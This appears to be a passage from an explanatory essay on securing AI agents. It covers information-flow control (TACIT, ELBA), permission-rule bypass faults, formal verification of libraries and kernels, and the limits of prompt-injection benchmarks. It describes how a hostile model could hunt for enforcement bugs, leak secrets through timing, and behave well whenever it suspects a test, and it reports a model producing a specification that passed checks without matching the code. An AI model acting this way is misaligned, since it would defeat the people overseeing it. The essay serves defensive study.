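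Even a proof that a system leaks nothing covers only the observations included in its mathematical model. Programs on the same computer compete for its processor and memory, so one can affect another's speed in ways the mathematical model leaves out. For most systems, a realistic aim is to reduce leakage to an acceptable rate, which depends on the secret. A slow leak might take months to reveal a long document but only a moment to reveal a yes-or-no answer.

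### Faults in the code that enforces the rules

Software can fail to enforce a correct policy. Zhou and colleagues cite a user's report from March 2026 that a regression in Claude Code let some commands bypass its permission rules. A hostile model would search for such faults, which an honest model might trigger by accident.

TACIT's trusted base includes an experimental compiler feature and library code that programmers have vouched for as safe. Safe mode also assumes that most of Scala's core library is safe and gives agents access to it. In an example from Odersky and colleagues, a library stores the results of earlier calculations in a variable that the compiler doesn't track. Before marking the library as safe, a programmer has to confirm that the variable holds only earlier results and that the function producing them always gives the same answer for the same input. A formal proof could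 replace this judgement, as one has for comparable code in Rust.

ELBA needs less new code for information-flow control because it reuses LIO, for which other researchers had already published soundness proofs. Zhou and colleagues still have to trust the Haskell type checker and interpreter, and their own proof covers a simplified description of the system. That description omits the model's randomness, for example, which they consider irrelevant to the properties they tested.

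Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property, could reduce the risk of such faults. It used to take too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, which took 20 person-years to verify according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the same post, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

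EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the stated limits of those proofs. Anthropic started with fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to try to make it fail. It turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical statement about every input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a small, separate program called the Rocq kernel checked them.

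| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One kernel | 239 test entry points in 123 libraries |
| What the proofs establish | The code does exactly what its specification says | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Conditions | A published list of assumptions | Inputs under 64 MB, one thread, a RISC-V processor, a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory |
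| Effort | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The comparison exaggerates the reduction in effort, because seL4's proof establishes much more about its code and "a few weeks" leaves out how many people worked on the project. The reduction is still large. The work is also spreading beyond RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the far more complicated design that many servers use. Both projects proved properties of compiled programs, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

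The choice of properties to prove matters as much as the price of proving them. Anthropic's proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs, and they cover only single-threaded programs. The shop's most dangerous fault occurs when two refund requests for A-17 arrive at once, and a program that pays both can exit normally. A useful proof for the shop would have to show that no order ever gets more than one refund, however many requests arrive together. The refund check is small enough to make this a reasonable goal.

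Different properties also need separate proofs. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, announced a proof that the kernel enforces confidentiality on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design. It had already proved there that the code matches its specification and that the kernel protects applications' integrity. Together, these proofs establish that seL4 isolates applications from each other, under the listed assumptions. But agent sandboxes that share a host's kernel mostly run on Linux or macOS, whose kernels are much larger and have no comparable proof.

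Models can already find faults in the hosts. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK into formal models. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are timing faults that could, for example, pay a refund twice.

They caution that a proof about such a translation may not apply to the original program. In one test, Claude had to model a particular database's version of a well-known protocol. It returned essentially the version from the original research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with the database. Across frontier models, such specifications scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a fixed program whose rules people can verify. If the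 translation is sound, the model that wrote the proof doesn't have to be honest, because the checker would reject a false proof, though people still have to read the statement being proved.

### What can tests show about a hostile model?

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many results on prompt injection, no longer separates good defences from bad ones when the models are strong. Zhou and colleagues ran its 105 Slack attack combinations in three styles on four models. Every model resisted every attack without any policies, in both ELBA and CaMeL, so even a useless defence would get a perfect score on these attacks.

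Attacks may still sometimes work against a model with a perfect score. In ELBA, each model faced 315 attacks without policies. If the trials had been independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of almost 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, an attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real uncertainty is greater because the trials combined only five malicious goals with 21 tasks, so they weren't independent.

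The attacks are also fixed. Their wording was public before these models came out, and an attacker whose first approach fails will try something else. In adaptive tests, a person or program revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Zhou and colleagues cite two papers that argue for such tests, along with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failure depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so a better attacker may still succeed later.

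In a simulated compromise, researchers assume that an attack has succeeded and test what the remaining controls prevent. ELBA's policies blocked every injection in such a test, while up to 42 per cent succeeded without them. Zhou and colleagues give no confidence interval for the result with policies because the enforcement is deterministic. The runs mainly check the implementation, as in TACIT's secrecy trials.

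Of the three kinds of test, this is the most relevant to a hostile model, but it simulated a weaker adversary. Only the sub-agents that read injected text were compromised, and they received the attacker's instructions as a simple prompt. For every model, more than half of the injections failed even without policies, so the compromised sub-agents often didn't do what the attacker wanted. A model with its own harmful aims could plan across many rounds, study the policies and behave well whenever it suspected a test.

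The scoring in these tests can also miss harm. In TACIT's secrecy benchmark, Odersky and colleagues checked whether secret content appeared in the agent's output, but that check can't detect a leak through timing. In ELBA's simulation, an attack counted as successful only if it achieved one of AgentDojo's five malicious goals. A refund agent that paid $80 to every customer who asked would break none of the shop's rules, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only violations.
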